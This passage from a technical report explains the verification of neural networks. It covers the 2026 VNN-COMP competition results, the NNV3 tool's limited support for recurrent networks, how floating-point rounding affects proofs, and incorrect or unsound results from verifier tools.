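However, these results describe the hardest models in each class, and a particular network may be much easier to analyse. The hand proof for the one-number network in the first section takes only a few lines, although it covers strings of every length in exact arithmetic. Alsmann and Lange designed their models to check computations, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything similar. Trained networks can still be hard to analyse, though. Akintunde and colleagues' run on a small network had not finished after 24 hours.

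Undecidability rules out only a verifier that is both sound and complete for every model. A sound verifier can return "unknown" in difficult cases, and developers can choose a network that is easy to analyse, such as a contracting one. Alsmann and Lange describe the formal verification of state space models as largely unexplored and suggest incomplete methods as a practical approach.

### What the verification competition tests

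An annual competition measures how many practical problems verifiers can solve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit within which the tool must either prove the specification or find a counterexample.

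The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or about 94%. The totals may include a few instances from the other track, since the report lists 25 benchmarks for one tool in a track that had 24. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Many of these problems are NP-hard in general, but this worst-case difficulty doesn't prevent verifiers from solving a large share of the cases that people submit.

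The developers of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV say that their tools support recurrent networks, but the competition probably didn't test this. The report's summary table of network types covers 25 benchmarks and lists no recurrent network. Five benchmarks are missing from it:

| Benchmark | Type of network |
|---|---|
| `challenging_certified_training_2026` | Convolutional image classifiers |
| `isomorphic_acasxu_2026` and `monotonic_acasxu_2026` | Judging by the names, versions of ACAS Xu, a set of feedforward networks for avoiding aircraft collisions |
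| `smart_turn_multimodal_2026` | Probably a transformer for sound and a convolutional network for video |
| `adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026` | Not described |

The Smart Turn benchmark seemed the most likely to be recurrent, because the model of that name predicts from sound and video whether a speaker has finished. According to its model card, *Smart Turn Multimodal*, it combines the audio encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper with a convolutional video network. The audio-only model it extends, *Smart Turn v3.x*, adds only a simple linear classifier to that encoder. Neither card lists a recurrent layer, so if the benchmark uses the multimodal model, only the cruise-control network could still be recurrent.

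Some of the competition's networks process sequences, but they only see a fixed window of input. Smart Turn Multimodal uses eight seconds of sound and the last 32 video frames. In a Collins Aerospace benchmark, a convolutional network estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component from recent sensor readings. A fixed window avoids the problem of unlimited length, but the network can't use anything older than the window. The 94% is therefore weak evidence of how well these tools verify networks with a hidden state.

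Even for networks without recurrence, verification can leave large uncertainty about worst-case accuracy. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It ran out of time on 5% of them. The worst network had an ordinary accuracy of 85.4% and a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with 14.3% of the images unresolved, so its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

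### NNV3 and recurrent networks

NNV is one of the few tools whose developers have published methods for recurrent networks, based on the star sets described in the previous section. The previous version introduced support for recurrent networks but required a fixed number of steps. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present the latest version in *NNV3*. It adds an analysis for what they call time-dependent networks, in which the number of steps can vary within a given range. The range still needs an upper limit.

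Tumlin and colleagues evaluate NNV3 on graph networks, video classifiers and several other kinds of model, but not on a recurrent network. They say it doesn't yet handle attention or models that generate output one token at a time. NNV3 therefore cannot verify the hybrid language models in which most recurrent layers now appear.

NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode that only needs to run the network on sample inputs, so it could in principle work with any architecture. It uses conformal prediction to construct a set that contains the outputs for most inputs, and reports success if no output in the set violates the specification. Tumlin and colleagues use 9,230 calibration samples per property for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. The binomial formula for ordinary tests gives almost exactly the same result, since one failure in 9,230 random tests supports a failure rate below 0.1% at that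 confidence. Success in this mode therefore bounds the failure rate on inputs from the sampling distribution, but does not prove that every input meets the specification.

### Rounding

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because the format can't represent $10^8+1$. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier and the program that runs the network may therefore calculate different outputs for the same input.

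In a recurrent network, each rounding error carries into the next state. For a state near 1, a single rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes the value by at most about $6\times10^{-8}$. In a contracting network that halves differences at each step, these errors add up to at most $1.2\times10^{-7}$, however long the sequence is. If differences shrink by only 0.1% per step, the limit is $6\times10^{-5}$, and if they don't shrink at all, a million steps can add up to an error of 0.06. Rounding errors in half precision are about 8,000 times larger, which would raise the limit in the 0.1% case to about 0.5. A proof with a small margin may therefore not apply to the network as it runs.

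If developers verify a network and then compress its weights to 8 bits, the verification does not cover the compressed network. NNV3 can verify a whole range of weights at once, but only for fully connected layers and for convolutional layers that process images. On a digit classifier, it proved that 69 of 100 images would keep the right class if the weights of one layer changed by up to the amount that corresponds to 8-bit rounding. It does not yet model the rounding that occurs while the compressed network runs.

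Borderline cases are hard to judge. Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance. But a specification can hold exactly as written and fail once its conditions are relaxed, so one tool could prove it while another refuted it, and both could count as correct.

In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its conditions exactly, and they ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violated the specification exactly, the counterexample was valid and any claimed proof was counted as wrong. If the output violated it only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but tools that claimed a proof were not penalised. Suppose an output of 0.5 or more is a violation. A tool finds an input for which it calculates 0.50002, but the organisers'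 program returns 0.49997. The tool scores for its counterexample, and another tool can still score for proving that the output stays below 0.5. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, the organisers' result is reproducible but doesn't settle what exact arithmetic would give, because their program rounds too.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. The competition recorded 1,135 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 955 came from one new tool, Agate, whose developer traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug. NeuralSAT had 94 and still finished fourth, while the winner had one.

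False proofs are much harder to catch than false counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network on the proposed input. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns the same ten points as a true one. SobolBox, for instance, reports some specifications as proved after sampling the network's outputs and searching for their extremes. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 of them and recorded only two incorrect results for it.

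Two benchmarks test whether verifiers report false proofs. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino turned 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks, so the correct answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual gradient attacks. A verifier that reports a proof for an instance with a known counterexample must have a bug or an unsound method. But both benchmarks use feedforward networks, so they wouldn't expose an error in the code that handles recurrence.

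That code needs the same kind of test, as the conflicting results of Jacoby and colleagues and Tran and colleagues for the same small recurrent network suggest. A simple check is to run the network on many allowed inputs and see whether every hidden state falls within the verifier's bounds. ACT's developers, who also entered their verifier, use a check of this kind. A single state outside the bounds reveals a bug or a rounding effect, but finding none doesn't prove that the verifier is sound.

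In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so it is easier to get right. Such checks would matter more as language models write more of the verifiers. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and it finished second with no recorded incorrect result.
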